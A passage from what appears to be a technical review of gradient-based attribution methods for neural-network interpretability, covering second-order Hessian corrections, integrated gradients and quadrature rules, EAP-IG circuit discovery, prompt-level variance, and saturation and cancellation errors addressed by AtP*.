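| Pythia-410M, greater-than | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
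| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

Five steps work very well on IOI in four of the five models. Zhang and Wang also report a drop from 7.4% to 0.6% after one step for Gemma-2-2B on the greater-than task, but this figure is hard to interpret because, as they note, Gemma's tokenizer is incompatible with the task.

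On IOI with Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error. As in the running example, the patches are too long for a quadratic approximation. Adding third-order terms also failed, as did two approximations to the Hessian term, one of which replaced the exact HVP with a finite difference of gradients. Even the exact HVP overshoots here, so computing it differently would probably not help.

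The factual tasks are a bigger problem because errors of 32% to 64% remain after five steps. In Pythia-410M, the correction removes about 70% of the median error for attention heads but lowers the error on the five most important heads only from 68.7% to 65.6%.

More steps seem unlikely to close this gap. On Gemma-2-9B, the error is 57.0% with one step and 56.9% with five. On the three smaller models, five steps and IG give almost the same error, although they evaluate the response curve at different points. Both methods should converge to the measured effect as the number of steps grows, so ordinary truncation error is unlikely to explain why they agree with each other but not with the measurement. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the two grids of gradients they compared.

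One possible explanation is that the response curve has a jump so narrow that both methods miss it. Another is that the estimates describe a different intervention from the exact patches, such as one that changes several heads together. The reported errors are not enough to tell these explanations apart. A researcher who finds such a gap could measure one affected head's response curve at about 50 points, which would reveal all but the narrowest jumps.

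### Isolated effects and cross terms

One backward pass gives the correct first-order score for every component at once. The same is not true of second-order corrections. Suppose the vector δ contains the patch directions of all components, and Hᵢⱼ is the block of the Hessian that links components i and j. A joint HVP gives component i the correction

½ δᵢᵀ(Hδ)ᵢ = ½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i

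Only the Hᵢᵢ term contributes to the effect of patching component i alone. The others are cross terms, which describe how component i interacts with the other patches.

For example, let the metric be the product xy, with both x and y at 0 in the unpatched run and at 1 in the other run. Patching either one alone has no effect. The joint HVP is (1, 1), so each component receives a correction of 0.5. These corrections add up to 1, the effect of patching both, but they are wrong as estimates of the isolated effects.

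Zhang and Wang define the correction with isolated terms, and their error guarantee for a set of components depends on that definition. They state that cross terms do not affect the ranking of individual components, but that is true only if the cross terms never enter the scores. It is unclear from their reported times whether they computed a separate HVP for each component or one joint HVP per prompt. Correcting all components of Pythia-410M took less than three times as long as attribution patching, which would be impossible with a separate HVP for each of its 384 heads. But the one-step runs on models with 8 to 9 billion parameters took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours, far longer than a single joint HVP per prompt should need.

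For connections between components, the evidence is clearer. In Zhang and Wang's first set of results, correcting all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 took 5.8 seconds for 100 examples, so the connections must have shared passes. Their second set uses what they call exact isolated-edge scores. Between the two sets, the score for how much of the full model's performance the selected circuits recover on IOI with the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B rose from 0.26 to 1.57 for the one-step correction, but only from 0.26 to 0.27 for edge attribution patching. The evaluation procedure also changed, but that can hardly explain a large rise for only one of the methods.

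With isolated scores, the five-step correction produced circuits that matched the full model's behavior more closely than those from edge attribution patching in five of six combinations of model and task. The one-step correction did so in four. The new results do not include Llama-3.1-8B, but in the initial results, circuits from edge attribution patching matched that model's behavior better than those from either correction on two of three tasks.

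Isolated corrections can be computed with one HVP per component, at least for a short list of candidates. An approximation that takes less compute is to flip the sign of each patch direction at random before the joint HVP, multiply each result by the same signed direction, and average over several draws. The isolated terms keep their sign in every draw, while the cross terms change sign and tend to cancel. In the example with xy, both corrections are 0.5 when the signs match and −0.5 when they differ, so they average to the correct value of 0. With thousands of components, the cross terms may need many draws to cancel.

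### The comparison with integrated gradients

The table has no IG results for the larger models because Zhang and Wang say IG would take about 25 GPU-days per task, which they call infeasible. They did run the five-step correction on those models, although by their count it takes as many backward passes per head as IG with ten gradients.

They say that the multi-step correction reuses local curvature information, but their algorithm computes a new gradient and a new HVP at every step, so it reuses nothing. They measured one HVP correction at 2.8 times the running time of one gradient, so five steps should have taken at least as long as ten gradients if each head moved separately. Moving all heads together would have been much faster, but IG could have used the same shortcut. The estimate of 25 GPU-days therefore probably reflects how they implemented IG rather than a disadvantage of the method.

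Neither method is clearly more accurate, either. In paired tests on nine tasks, the five-step correction did significantly better on two, by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, and the other seven were ties. The large advantage listed for GPT-2 on the greater-than task is doubtful, because the errors of 23.3% and 33.0% differ by almost 10 points while the difference in the paired test is only 0.16 points.

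The claim that the correction matches IG with less than a third of the computation has a similar problem. It is based on IOI with Pythia-410M, where the five-step correction had an error of 18.0% and IG with 35 gradients had an error of 18.5%. IG with only ten gradients had an error of 17.3%, lower than both.

On a smooth curve, well-placed gradients alone can be more accurate than second-order steps. In the running example, averaging ten gradients taken at the midpoints of ten equal intervals gives an error of 0.001, compared with 0.017 for five second-order steps.

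### Other corrections

Integrated Hessians, originally designed to measure interactions between input features, averages second derivatives along a path. On IOI with GPT-2, it left an error of 10.2% on the top five heads, compared with 3.0% for the five-step correction. Zhang and Wang explain that it gives δᵀHδ a weight of about 1/4 instead of the 1/2 in Taylor's formula. The original method also averages gradients along the path, which supplies the missing 1/4 for a quadratic function. The poor result may therefore reflect how Zhang and Wang adapted the method.

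Two other methods modify the backward pass without computing second derivatives. AtP\* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) addresses saturated attention and canceling effects, and GIM changes how gradients pass through the softmax. On 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, both gave smaller improvements than the HVP correction.

| Method | Error, attention heads | Error, neurons before activation |
|---|---|---|
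| Attribution patching | 4.4% | 35.2% |
| AtP\* | 2.9% | 33.8% |
| GIM | 2.6% | 31.4% |
| One-step HVP | 1.0% | 11.7% |

AtP\* had no official code, so Zhang and Wang wrote their own version from the published description. On the most important heads, GIM had a larger error than attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. GIM was designed to produce scores that identify faithful circuits rather than scores that match individual patching effects.

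Some methods that score input tokens also use second derivatives. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) combines Hessian-based sensitivity with two other measures of a token's influence. The combined score does not estimate a patching effect, so the error bounds above do not apply to it.

### A warning score for unreliable estimates

The size of the second-order term can also indicate whether to trust an attribution score. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score, for which higher values mean less reliable estimates:

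R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|f′(0)|)

R is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. A value far below 1 suggests that the straight line fits well. When R is close to 1, the correction is as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. In the running example, R is 1.52 but the actual error is 0.81 times the estimate, so R overestimates the error but correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable.

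R can also be 0 when the error is large. The curve σ(4t) starts at the midpoint of the sigmoid, where its slope is 1 and its second derivative is 0, so R = 0. Attribution patching therefore estimates that moving from t = 0 to t = 1 has an effect of 1. The actual effect is 0.482 because the curve flattens later, so the estimate is 107% too high.

Zhang and Wang tested how well R detects relative errors above 50% in 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, was 0.70. A cutoff of R = 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates, including 89% of those with large errors, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

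These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates had a large error, but only about 3% of the unflagged ones did. A low score is therefore fairly reassuring, but a high score is weak evidence of a large error. The figures also imply that ranking the flagged estimates by R would be worse than a random order for finding the large errors, because a random order would have given an AUC of at least 0.75.

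Detection was much better outside the quarter of components with the smallest patches, with an AUC above 0.97 in each of the other three quarters. Zhang and Wang found the same pattern when they grouped components by the size of the measured effect. Many of the mistakes therefore involve components with small effects, for which a large relative error matters less.

They propose using R to choose which components to correct, applying the HVP only to those with high scores. On IOI with GPT-2, a cutoff of 0.1 gave 91% of the full improvement with 26% of the stated computation. But calculating R already requires δᵀHδ, and adding half of that number to the attribution score takes almost no further computation. The stated saving seems to leave out the computation needed to calculate R for every component.

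The score is more useful for deciding where to use additional steps or exact patches. In GPT-2, the head that attribution patching ranked 27th instead of 7th had R = 1.32, well above the cutoff. Its attribution score was 0.174, its corrected score was 0.404, and its measured effect was 0.765. The correction moved the estimate in the right direction but left it 47% too low. A single exact patch would have given the correct value.

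## Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients (IG) uses slopes measured along the path of a patch, rather than using second derivatives at the starting point to predict how the slope will change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to explain a network's predictions in terms of its inputs, such as the pixels of an image. Researchers now also use it on internal activations.

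### Definition and completeness

Suppose an activation moves in a straight line from a to a + δ. The IG attribution of entry i is

IGᵢ = δᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂aᵢ (a + tδ) dt

This is the change in entry i multiplied by the average partial derivative with respect to that entry along the path. The vector a can hold one component or many that change together.

At each point on the path, the products of δᵢ and the partial derivatives add up to the slope f′(t). By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the attributions therefore add up to the total change in the metric:

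Σ IGᵢ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It holds for continuous functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, which includes networks with ReLUs.

The motivating example for integrated gradients (IG) is the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient score gives x an attribution of 0, even though the output is 1 higher than at x = 0. IG gives x an attribution of 1 because the path from 0 to 2 includes the interval where the function rises.

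### One component moved alone

If only one component changes, this total is its patching effect, so the only remaining error comes from approximating the integral with a finite number of gradients (quadrature).

A single patched run gives the same total exactly and takes less computation. IG is more useful for dividing a total among the entries of a vector, or among components that move together, which one patched run cannot do. But the single-component case is convenient for studying quadrature error, because the estimate can be compared with the exact answer.

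### Quadrature rules

Quadrature rules differ in where they evaluate the gradients and how they weight them. The table shows five rules applied to the running example, whose patching effect is 0.762. K is the number of equal intervals, and the error orders hold when the response curve is smooth.

| Rule | Where it takes slopes | Error shrinks as | 3 slopes | 5 slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left endpoint | Start of each interval | 1/K | 0.738 | 0.753 |
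| Midpoint | Middle of each interval | 1/K² | 0.774 | 0.766 |
| Trapezoid | Both ends of each interval | 1/K² | 0.710 | 0.748 |
| Simpson | Ends and middle of each pair of intervals, with weights 1, 4, 1 | 1/K⁴ | 0.807 | 0.761 |
| Gauss–Legendre | n unevenly spaced points in each interval | 1/K²ⁿ | 0.766 | 0.762 |

The Gauss–Legendre entries use a single interval. The rule's positions and weights make the weighted sum of n slopes equal the exact integral whenever the slope is a polynomial in t of degree 2n − 1 or less. For three slopes, the positions are t = 0.113, 0.5 and 0.887, and the weights are in the ratio 5:8:5.

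Simpson's rule is Richardson extrapolation applied to the trapezoid rule. The trapezoid estimates with one and two intervals are 0.420 and 0.710, and (4 × 0.710 − 0.420) / 3 gives Simpson's 0.807. The two-interval trapezoid estimate and Simpson's estimate both use three points, and both are off by about 6 to 7%. Averaging the gradients at two midpoints gives 0.786, which is 3% too high, so a higher-order rule isn't necessarily better when there are few points.

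With five points, Simpson's rule gives 0.761. Extrapolating once more, from 0.807 and 0.761, gives 0.758, which is less accurate. That step assumes that halving the intervals divides Simpson's error by 16, but here the error shrank by a factor of about 70 and changed sign. The order check suggests that extrapolation may be unreliable here, because the trapezoid estimates rise by 0.290 and then by 0.038, a ratio of 7.6 instead of the expected 4.

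The left-endpoint rule is unusually accurate on the running example. Its leading error, [f′(1) − f′(0)] / 2K, vanishes because the example has the same slope at both ends. The curve σ(4t), which has a patching effect of 0.482, is a fairer test. Averaging five gradients at left endpoints gives 0.574, which is 19% too high, while averaging five at midpoints is correct to within 0.1%.

The original IG formula evaluates the gradient at one endpoint of each interval, including the actual input but not the baseline, the reference input at the other end of the path. If t = 0 is the actual input, this is the left-endpoint rule. Moving each evaluation point half a step to the middle of its interval would take no extra computation and would usually reduce the quadrature error.

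### Midpoint gradients and second-order steps

Averaging K midpoint gradients and taking K second-order steps both give errors proportional to 1/K², but with different constants. Let C be the largest rate at which f″ changes along the path; C is at most L₃‖δ‖³. A second-order step of length h has an error of at most Ch³/6.

For the midpoint rule, let m be the middle of an interval. Expanding f in both directions from m gives

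f(m + h/2) − f(m − h/2) − h f′(m) = ∫₀^(h/2) (h/2 − u) [f″(m + u) − f″(m − u)] du

The terms containing f″(m) cancel, just as they do in a central difference. The bracket is at most 2Cu, so the integral is at most Ch³/24. Adding up K intervals of length 1/K gives bounds of

C / 24K² for midpoint gradients and C / 6K² for second-order steps.

The midpoint bound is four times smaller than the second-order bound, and the midpoint method doesn't need a second backward pass at each step. If we count only backward passes, K second-order steps use the same number as 2K midpoint gradients, for which the bound is 16 times smaller. In the running example, five midpoint gradients have an error of 0.0043, about a quarter of the error of five second-order steps, which closely matches the theory.

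These ratios apply to smooth curves with enough steps for the leading error to dominate. They don't explain the near-ties that Zhang and Wang found between IG and second-order steps at equal compute. Their main text gives the number of interpolation steps in the IG baseline but not the quadrature rule. An endpoint sum would have put IG at a disadvantage, so the results should not be read as a test of midpoint gradients.

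### The completeness gap as an error check

The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the computed attributions and the measured change in the metric. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this gap and adding steps if it is too large. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear.

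A large gap proves that something is wrong. A small gap is weaker evidence, because errors of opposite sign can cancel in the sum. Suppose the metric is

M(x, y) = σ(4x − 2) − σ(4y − 2)

and both x and y move from 0 to 1. The correct attributions are 0.762 and −0.762. A single gradient at the start gives 0.420 and −0.420. Both estimates are 45% too small, but they add up to zero, which is exactly the measured change.

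Repeating the calculation with more steps and comparing each attribution separately would reveal this error. With two left-endpoint gradients, the attributions become 0.710 and −0.710. But agreement between step counts can also mislead, as it did in Hu and colleagues' experiment, so both checks are worth making.

### A method that closes the gap by construction

Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), a variant of IG for images, always satisfies completeness. For each interval, it measures the change d in the output and divides that change among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients:

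contribution of pixel i = d · gᵢ² / Σ gⱼ²

The contributions within an interval add up to d, and the values of d add up to the total change. As long as no gradient along the path is zero everywhere, the gap is zero for any number of steps, so it can't be used to check whether there are enough steps.

The attributions themselves depend on the number of steps. In *Strengthening Interpretability*, Singhi and Kumari (2024) tried to replicate the original IDGI results on ten image classifiers and varied the number of steps from 8 to 128. One of their measures was the insertion score, which is higher if adding pixels in order of importance quickly restores the classifier's confidence. They argue that IDGI is more sensitive to step count than plain IG because IDGI relies on a first-order Taylor approximation within each interval.

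| Classifier and method | 32 steps | 64 steps | 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, IG | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.135 |
| InceptionV3, IG with IDGI | 0.382 | 0.409 | 0.419 |
| DenseNet169, IG | 0.125 | 0.128 | 0.130 |
| DenseNet169, IG with IDGI | 0.268 | 0.359 | 0.388 |

Singhi and Kumari conclude from InceptionV3 that using more than about 32 steps brings little improvement. This is not a safe general rule, since doubling the steps from 32 to 64 on DenseNet169 raised their IDGI score by a third. A stable insertion score also does not guarantee that the individual attributions have converged, because it measures how useful the ranking of pixels is.

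They also noticed a numerical problem with guided IG, a variant that chooses its path as it goes to avoid large gradients. Its attribution maps looked very different on a CPU and a GPU. One plausible explanation is that small rounding differences change which pixels the method moves first and the two paths then diverge, which can't happen with a fixed straight path.

Singhi and Kumari compared attribution maps before and after JPEG compression of the image, and found that adding IDGI made the maps much more stable. But compression changes the input far more than rounding does, so their comparison mainly tests sensitivity to the image. They did not measure the difference between CPU and GPU, and their result does not establish that IDGI would remove it.

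### Moving several components together

When several components change at once, IG divides their joint effect among them, and the shares may differ from the patching effects. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). x₁ is the smaller value along the straight path, so IG attributes the whole change in output to x₁.

Patching gives different answers. Changing either variable alone from its baseline value has no effect, because the other is still zero. Resetting either variable to zero from its input value lowers the output by 1. Shapley–Shubik, a method from economics that averages over the orders in which the variables could change, gives each variable a credit of one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between IG and Shapley–Shubik is somewhat subjective.

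The attraction of moving everything together is that it takes far less computation. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use this idea to score the connections between components. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), works as follows:

1. Save all activations from a clean and a corrupted prompt.
2. Blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in m different proportions, and run the network forward and backward on each blend.
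3. Average the gradients at the input of each component.
4. Score each connection by multiplying the average gradient at the receiving component by the difference in the sending component's activation between the two original prompts.

With m = 5, this takes roughly five times as long as plain edge attribution patching, regardless of the number of connections. The per-head IG in Zhang and Wang's experiments moves one head at a time, so its running time grows with the number of heads.

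EAP-IG scores include interactions, because all components change together as the embeddings change. In the earlier example with the metric xy, the average gradient gives each component a score of 0.5, as a joint HVP does, even though patching either one alone has no effect.

EAP-IG scores can also differ from patching effects when there are no interactions, because moving the embeddings at a constant rate doesn't make later activations move at a constant rate. Suppose an input e moves from 0 to 1, a component computes z = e², and the metric is z². The patching effect of z is 1. At a fraction t of the path, z is t² and the metric's gradient with respect to z is 2t², which averages 2/3 over the path. Because z changes by 1 in total, its EAP-IG score approaches 2/3 as the number of steps grows. Completeness therefore doesn't generally hold for EAP-IG scores of internal connections, and a gap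 between these scores and the measured effects may not be a quadrature error.

### What EAP-IG improves

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks with GPT-2 Small. They used the scores to select circuits, replaced the activations on all connections outside each circuit with corrupted ones, and measured how much of the original behavior remained. They call a circuit faithful if the behavior survives this replacement.

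EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as those from plain edge attribution patching. The largest improvements were on subject–verb agreement and on naming the category a word belongs to. For subject–verb agreement, the plain method's circuits were completely unfaithful with fewer than 1,000 connections, partly because the method missed an essential connection from the embeddings to the first MLP. On IOI, circuits from both methods recovered only about 60% of the behavior when scored with the logit difference, compared with more than 80% for circuits based on exact patching.

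The improvement does not seem to come from better estimates of individual patching effects. EAP-IG scores had a higher linear correlation with the measured effects on every task, always above 0.8, but the overall estimation error was not consistently lower, and the rank correlation across all connections was worse. EAP-IG agreed better with exact patching mainly on the top 50 or so connections, which matter most for a small circuit.

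This also helps to explain why so few steps were enough. Hanna and colleagues varied the number of steps on three tasks and found that circuits from three or more steps were about equally faithful. They suggest that accurate integration may matter little for finding circuits, and that clean and corrupted prompts may be closer together than an image and an all-black baseline.

Averaging only the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs worked almost as well. EAP-IG outperformed this baseline on only one of the six tasks. The average is the trapezoid rule with a single interval, so it requires no blended inputs. It would not help on the running example, where the slope is 0.420 at both ends, but on σ(4t) it reduces the error from 107% to 11%.

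Hanna and colleagues also compared interpolating the embeddings with a method by Marks and colleagues that interpolates the activations one layer at a time. The layer-by-layer method takes more computation in deeper networks but produced circuits of similar faithfulness. Unlike attribution patching, EAP-IG can also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as its metric, because the gradient is generally nonzero on blended inputs.

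### Variation between prompts

Better quadrature reduces only one source of error. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much scores and circuits vary with the prompts. When they computed the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 Small on individual prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For scores from plain edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

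Méloux and colleagues attribute the second result to noise added by the gradient approximation, but the standard deviations of the approximate scores were generally lower than those of the exact effects. The ratio rose because the means fell even further, so at least part of the increase probably reflects underestimated effects.

An average over prompts can be accurate even when the spread between prompts is large. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error is 10% of the mean if the standard deviation equals the mean, and 5% if it is half the mean. In the running example, going from five midpoint gradients to ten reduces the quadrature error from 0.6% to 0.1%. In a case like this, a researcher would gain more by using the extra computation on new prompts.

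Small errors in the averages can still change a circuit, because connections near the selection cutoff may move in or out. Méloux and colleagues created 100 resampled datasets by drawing prompts with replacement, then used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared connections divided by the number in either circuit. The average was 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections. Circuits from new or paraphrased datasets were more similar, with averages of 0.79 and 0.80.

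The choice of method also affects which connections a circuit contains. On the greater-than task with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues compared circuits from several methods with a 28-connection reference circuit. The EAP-IG circuit had 16 connections, all of them in the reference, and an index of 0.571. The version that interpolates activations gave a 17-connection circuit with only four connections in the reference and an index of 0.098. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so similar performance did not imply similar structure. The EAP-IG result also shows that the index can be low just because one circuit is larger than the other.

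Some of the other comparisons are weaker evidence of instability. On IOI, a circuit from the two-gradient average shared only one connection with the reference. But all the IOI circuits in that comparison disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so none explained the behavior well.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 resampled datasets and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. This tests whether a circuit depends on the particular prompts. It would not detect a quadrature error that affects every dataset the same way.

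### The argument for a straight path

Any path between the two activations gives attributions that satisfy completeness, but different paths divide the total differently. For the product xy, moving x before y attributes the entire total to y, while the straight path attributes half to each variable.

*Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety research group Apollo Research, argues for the straight path because the directions inside a hidden layer have no natural coordinate system. If we rotate the coordinates so that the whole change in activation lies along one axis, only that axis should receive credit. A straight path satisfies this requirement, but a curved path leaves the axis somewhere and, for some functions, gives credit to a direction with no overall change.

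The argument also depends on a claim that only path methods satisfy four other requirements, including completeness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims in the 2017 paper. To characterize path methods, they add the requirement that no attribution is negative when the function never decreases between the baseline and the input. They also prove that several other sets of requirements single out IG. These results justify the straight path only to someone who accepts the requirements.

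One commenter on the post rejects completeness as a goal and sees no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline. Another asks whether IG is slower than replacing a feature with its baseline value. People who replied agree that it is for a single feature, but argue that IG is faster for scoring all pairs of features in two layers. With d features in each layer, they say replacement needs d² forward passes, while IG needs a number of backward passes proportional to d. The d² figure makes sense for measuring each pair's effect on the final loss. But d replacements should be enough to measure effects on the next layer's features, because each run shows the change in all of them.

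Apollo Research also leaves the choice of baseline open. Zero is an arbitrary reference for a hidden layer, and averages over a dataset are inconsistent between layers, because feeding one layer's average activation forward doesn't generally produce the next layer's average. Using a contrasting prompt as the baseline avoids this inconsistency, since all the baseline activations come from one real run.

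### Activations the network never produces

A more basic objection to IG is that the points between two activations may not resemble anything the network produces on real inputs. Hanna and colleagues note that their blends of two prompts exist only as embeddings, because no text corresponds to them. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar concern about Shapley–Shubik. They speculate that it could distort attributions by evaluating combinations of input and baseline features that may be very different from the training data.

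The objection has limited force when only one component is moved. The exact integral depends only on the two endpoints, so unusual behavior between them can only make the integral harder to approximate numerically. For example, a sudden jump midway along the path requires closely spaced gradients.

When several components move together, unusual behavior along the path can change the attributions themselves. Consider the metric

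M(x, y) = x + y + 3xy(x − y)

with x and y moving from 0 to 1. The last term is zero in the unpatched run, in the run with both patches, and in both runs with a single patch. Every patching experiment therefore shows two independent effects of 1. On the straight path, however, the partial derivatives are 1 + 3t² for x and 1 − 3t² for y. IG gives x an attribution of 2 and y an attribution of 0.

The completeness gap is zero in this example, and more steps only bring the estimates closer to 2 and 0. Averaging the gradients from just the two real runs also fails, giving 2.5 and −0.5. A gradient describes how the metric responds to small shifts around a run, and the network may never produce those shifts. It is unclear how often real networks behave this way, but patching x and y separately would reveal the discrepancy with two forward passes.

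## Near-zero gradients with large effects: saturation and cancellation

A component can have a near-zero gradient even though replacing its activation changes the output a lot. One cause is saturation, where the response curve is flat at the original activation and changes only further toward the replacement. Another is cancellation, where the component affects the metric along several routes whose gradients sum to nearly zero. Attribution patching gives such components low scores, so a researcher who checks only the highest scores with exact patches will miss these errors.

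### Saturation in an attention head

The logistic function σ(x) has a slope of 0.25 at x = 0 but only 0.0009 at x = 7. The softmax in an attention head behaves the same way. The head scores each token it can see by comparing that token's key vector with the current token's query vector. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, which the head uses to average the tokens' value vectors. Kramár and colleagues note that if only one key changes, the weight on that token is a logistic function of its score.

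Suppose a head puts 0.999 of its weight on token A, and let the metric be equal to that weight. Replacing A's key with the one from a contrasting prompt lowers A's score by 10. The response curve is then

f(t) = σ(6.907 − 10t)

The slope at the start is −10 × 0.999 × 0.001, or about −0.010. The full patch reduces the weight on A to 0.043, so the patching effect is −0.956, and attribution patching misses 99% of it.

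The second-order correction changes the estimate to −0.060, which is still 94% too small. Zhang and Wang's reliability score R is 5.0 here, which flags the estimate as unreliable. Averaging five midpoint gradients gives −0.964, because some of the points fall on the steep part of the curve.

The direction of the patch matters too. Starting from the other prompt, where the weight is 0.043, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.415, but the actual rise is 0.956. The estimate is poor but large enough for the key to stand out.

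Low precision can turn a tiny slope into exactly zero. BF16 has no numbers between 0.996 and 1, so software that stores attention weights in BF16 rounds 0.999 to 1. The factor 1 − 0.999 in the slope then becomes 0.

### Why a smaller step does not help

The table gives forward differences for the same key at several step sizes.

| Step h | Forward difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.956 |
| 0.75 | −0.857 |
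| 0.5 | −0.257 |
| 0.25 | −0.044 |
| 0.1 | −0.017 |
| 0.01 | −0.0105 |

As the step shrinks, the estimate approaches the correct slope of −0.010. Richardson extrapolation converges faster. Central differences at steps of 0.1 and 0.05 are −0.0117 and −0.0104, and combining them gives −0.00997, within 0.3% of the true slope. The order check also passes, with a ratio of 4.2, close to the theoretical value of 4.

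The slope estimate is accurate, but it does not help to predict the patching effect, which is 96 times as large as the slope. Detecting the drop requires information from further along the curve.

### Saturation in normalization layers

Normalization layers saturate when one contribution dominates the residual stream. Suppose the stream is (10, 1), the layer rescales it to length 1, and the metric is the first entry of the result, which is 0.995. Setting the 10 to zero lowers the metric by 0.995, to zero. The gradient predicts a fall of only 0.010, because a slightly smaller first entry still makes up nearly all of the vector's length.

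A common remedy is to freeze the rescaling factor, treating it as a constant during the backward pass. In the example, this predicts an effect of −0.995, which is exactly right. But if the metric is the second entry, setting the 10 to zero raises it from 0.0995 to 1, an effect of 0.90. The ordinary gradient predicts 0.099 and the frozen version predicts 0, because the whole effect comes from the rescaling. Kramár and colleagues expect freezing to help mainly with patches to the residual stream, as Nanda had suggested, but they leave testing this to later work.

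### Cancellation between paths

A component's output affects the final logits directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers that take it as input. The indirect effect often opposes the direct effect.

Suppose replacing a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, so the patching effect is 0.10. If the gradient estimate is exact for the direct effect but 10% too large in magnitude for the indirect effect, the score is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. If the indirect estimate is instead 10% too small in magnitude, the score is 1.00 − 0.81 = 0.19, nearly twice the true effect.

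Rounding errors grow the same way. If the gradient along each path is off by 1%, the total can be off by 0.019, or 19%. This is the same problem as subtracting two nearly equal outputs in a finite difference, except that the subtraction happens inside the backward pass. A component can therefore have an unreliable score even if every path is only mildly curved.

### AtP\*: recomputing the softmax

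AtP\*, published by Google DeepMind in 2024, was the first systematic attempt to fix both problems. Kramár and colleagues designed it to find the most important components among a very large number. In the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, far too many to patch one at a time.

For queries and keys, AtP\* calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses a gradient only for the rest of the network:

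1. Combine the replacement query or key with the other queries and keys from the unpatched run, and apply the softmax.
2. Subtract the original attention weights from the new ones.
3. Multiply each difference by the metric's gradient with respect to that weight, and add up the products.

In the example, the weight on A changes by −0.956 and the gradient with respect to it is 1, so the estimate is −0.956, which is exact because the metric depends linearly on the attention weights. In a real network, later layers still introduce some error.

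Keys need a shortcut, because each key affects the attention of every later token. Recomputing all the weights for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. But when one token's weight changes, softmax scales all the other weights by a common factor. If the weight on token t changes from w to w′, the estimate is

[(w′ − w) / (1 − w)] × (gₜ − ḡ)

where gₜ is the gradient with respect to the weight on t, and ḡ is the average of all such gradients under the original weights. The time is then proportional to the square of the prompt length, and the fix for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

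### GradDrop

AtP\* handles cancellation by breaking up the sum. Its GradDrop step runs one backward pass for each of the L layers, with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero. For each component, it adds up the absolute values of the resulting scores and divides by L − 1, because dropping the component's own layer usually gives a score of zero.

Suppose the component with the score of 0.01 is in a network of 24 layers, and its indirect effect runs through a single later layer. Dropping that layer gives a score of 1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 22 gives 0.01. The GradDrop score is (1.00 + 0.22) / 23 = 0.053. This is about half the true effect but five times the original score, so the component moves up the list.

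GradDrop also raises the scores of components whose paths truly cancel, but exact patching later rules those components out. The procedure takes L extra backward passes, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results.

To test whether cancellation explained the misses, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for the three neurons that GradDrop corrected most. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two ratios fit the explanation well. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

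### How many components AtP\* still missed

Kramár and colleagues ran their tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They patched components in order of their scores and counted the forward passes needed to find the K most important ones. Attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching random subsets or fixed blocks of components, and AtP\* improved on it.

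Plots of rank and compute show the change in missed components, but there is no single rate. On one prompt, which asks Pythia-12B to name the country Barcelona is in, plain attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low. Recomputing the softmax corrected most of these errors, and GradDrop made a smaller difference. For neurons, GradDrop greatly improved the worst misses.

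Averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit of GradDrop, because paths that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full method for single pairs of prompts. Over many prompts, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. They did not test how closely the scores match the effect sizes.

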